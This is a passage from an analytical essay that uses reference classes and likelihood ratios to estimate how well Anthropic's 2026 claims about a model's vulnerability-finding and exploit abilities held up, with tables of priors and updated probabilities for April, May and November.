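Severity is the most disputed part. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the ledger in September for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and whose own records had risen by 3,119%. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had graded, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and noted that Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 patched findings while the ledger listed 202.

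The outside firms sided with Claude. Of the 1,868 findings compared in Anthropic's November figures, the firms graded 1,411 (76%) high or critical. If the same share held for all 6,009 confirmed findings, about 4,500 would be serious. At the maintainers' rate of 51.3%, about 3,100 would be. Both estimates fit the "thousands" that Anthropic claimed in April. Carlini and colleagues had also projected more than a thousand critical flaws, but the evidence so far implies only about 600 among the confirmed findings, since the firms graded 189 of the 1,868 critical.

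The low number of patches is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it looks. Fixing flaws takes people, and Mozilla needed more than 100 contributors for its own effort. In October, curl's overloaded maintainers made all minor reports public, partly hoping to get help. There would probably be few patches by November whether or not most of the findings were real.

### Estimates for April, May and November

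The procedure starts with a rule for each claim:

- **Count:** by 31 December 2026, people outside Anthropic judge at least 2,000 of the model's findings to be real flaws of high or critical severity.
- **Exploits:** an outside index puts the model at least three months ahead of the earlier trend.
- **Finding:** in an outside test on the same code and with the same budget, the model finds at least twice as many real flaws as Opus 4.6.

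Next come the reference classes. The rates below use the evidence from earlier sections as if all of it had been available in April.

| Reference class | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier test scores | 89% | Three of three held up; shrunk toward 86% for all labs |
| Sellers' comparisons that favour their own product | 75% | Middle of the range from drug trials |
| Models withheld as dangerous | 45% | GPT-2 alone, shrunk toward 50% |
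| Large jumps above a benchmark trend | 20% | A guess, since nobody has counted them |

With equal weights, the first three classes average 70%, which is the prior for the claim about the number of flaws. The benchmark trend is relevant only to the other two claims, for which all four classes average 57%.

The evidence then needs likelihood ratios, and all of these probabilities are guesses:

| Evidence | Claim | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio |
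|---|---|---|---|---|
| April: contractors agree on 198 reports | Count | 90% | 40% | 2.3 |
| April: 181 exploits against 2 in Anthropic's own test | Exploits | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| April: more than twice as many crashes in Anthropic's own test | Finding | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| May: Mozilla grades 180 bugs high | Count | 80% | 15% | 5.3 |
| May: five flaws in curl become one | Count | 50% | 80% | 0.6 |
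| May: first model to finish AISI's company simulation | Exploits | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
| May: Firefox goes from 22 bugs to 271 | Finding | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| May: five flaws in curl become one | Finding | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| November: firms confirm 6,009 of 6,376 | Count | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| November: other AI tools find dozens of flaws in curl | Finding | 40% | 60% | 0.7 |
| November: Anthropic's scanner finds a high-severity flaw in curl | Finding | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |

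Multiplying the odds by these ratios gives:

| Claim | 7 April | End of May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Exploits | 80% | 93% | About 95% |
| Finding | 67% | 67% | 69% |

The November figure for exploits comes from Epoch AI's index, which has a 90% interval starting at three months. Multiplying by the figure as a new ratio would count AISI's tests twice, because the index already includes them.

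The 99% for the count is slightly too high because the ledger combines flaws found by several models. But even if other Claude models had found a third of the confirmed flaws, and only the lower share given by maintainers were serious, just over 2,000 serious flaws would remain.

The choice of reference class mattered most on launch day in April. Someone who started from GPT-2 alone would have given the count a 65% probability then, 86% by the end of May and 96% by November. Someone who started from Anthropic's record would have given it 95%, 98% and more than 99% on the same dates.

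The estimate for finding flaws hardly changed after launch day, because the later evidence was mixed and no outside test settled the question. Epoch AI reached a similar view in its June review. It considered the improvement in exploits clear, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought the model's advantage at finding flaws was mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Aisle had also reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already picked out the code.

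No single estimate covers the "watershed moment", which could mean that published flaws rose sharply in 2026 or that this model was responsible for the rise. Published flaws did rise sharply, but the evidence that this model was responsible is mixed, since other companies' tools were finding flaws at the same time.

### Judging the classes afterwards

Anthropic's record of accurate measurements was the most useful class for the count. It was a poor guide to the company's forecast of a 6-to-18-month lead, which belongs with executives' predictions. The benchmark trend helped with the exploits claim because outsiders could measure how far the model departed from it. The comparison with GPT-2 was almost no help in judging the flaws, and the class of AI-written bug reports would have misled readers badly. The advertising class was a good reason for caution about severity grades and the headline,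 but it could not show whether a particular boast was true.

One launch cannot show which class is better in general. A claim has an 89% probability of being true under the class of Anthropic's scores and 45% under the GPT-2 class, so a reader who thought the two classes equally reliable should favour the first by only about 2 to 1 after one claim turns out true. The three claims also came from one company and one model, so they are not three independent tests.

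Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who chooses weights and ratios in December, knowing about Firefox and the ledger, will tend to pick ones that make the April estimate look sensible. A fair test of the method would need to record the classes, weights and resolution rules for dozens of claims on launch day, then calculate a Brier score for the whole set.
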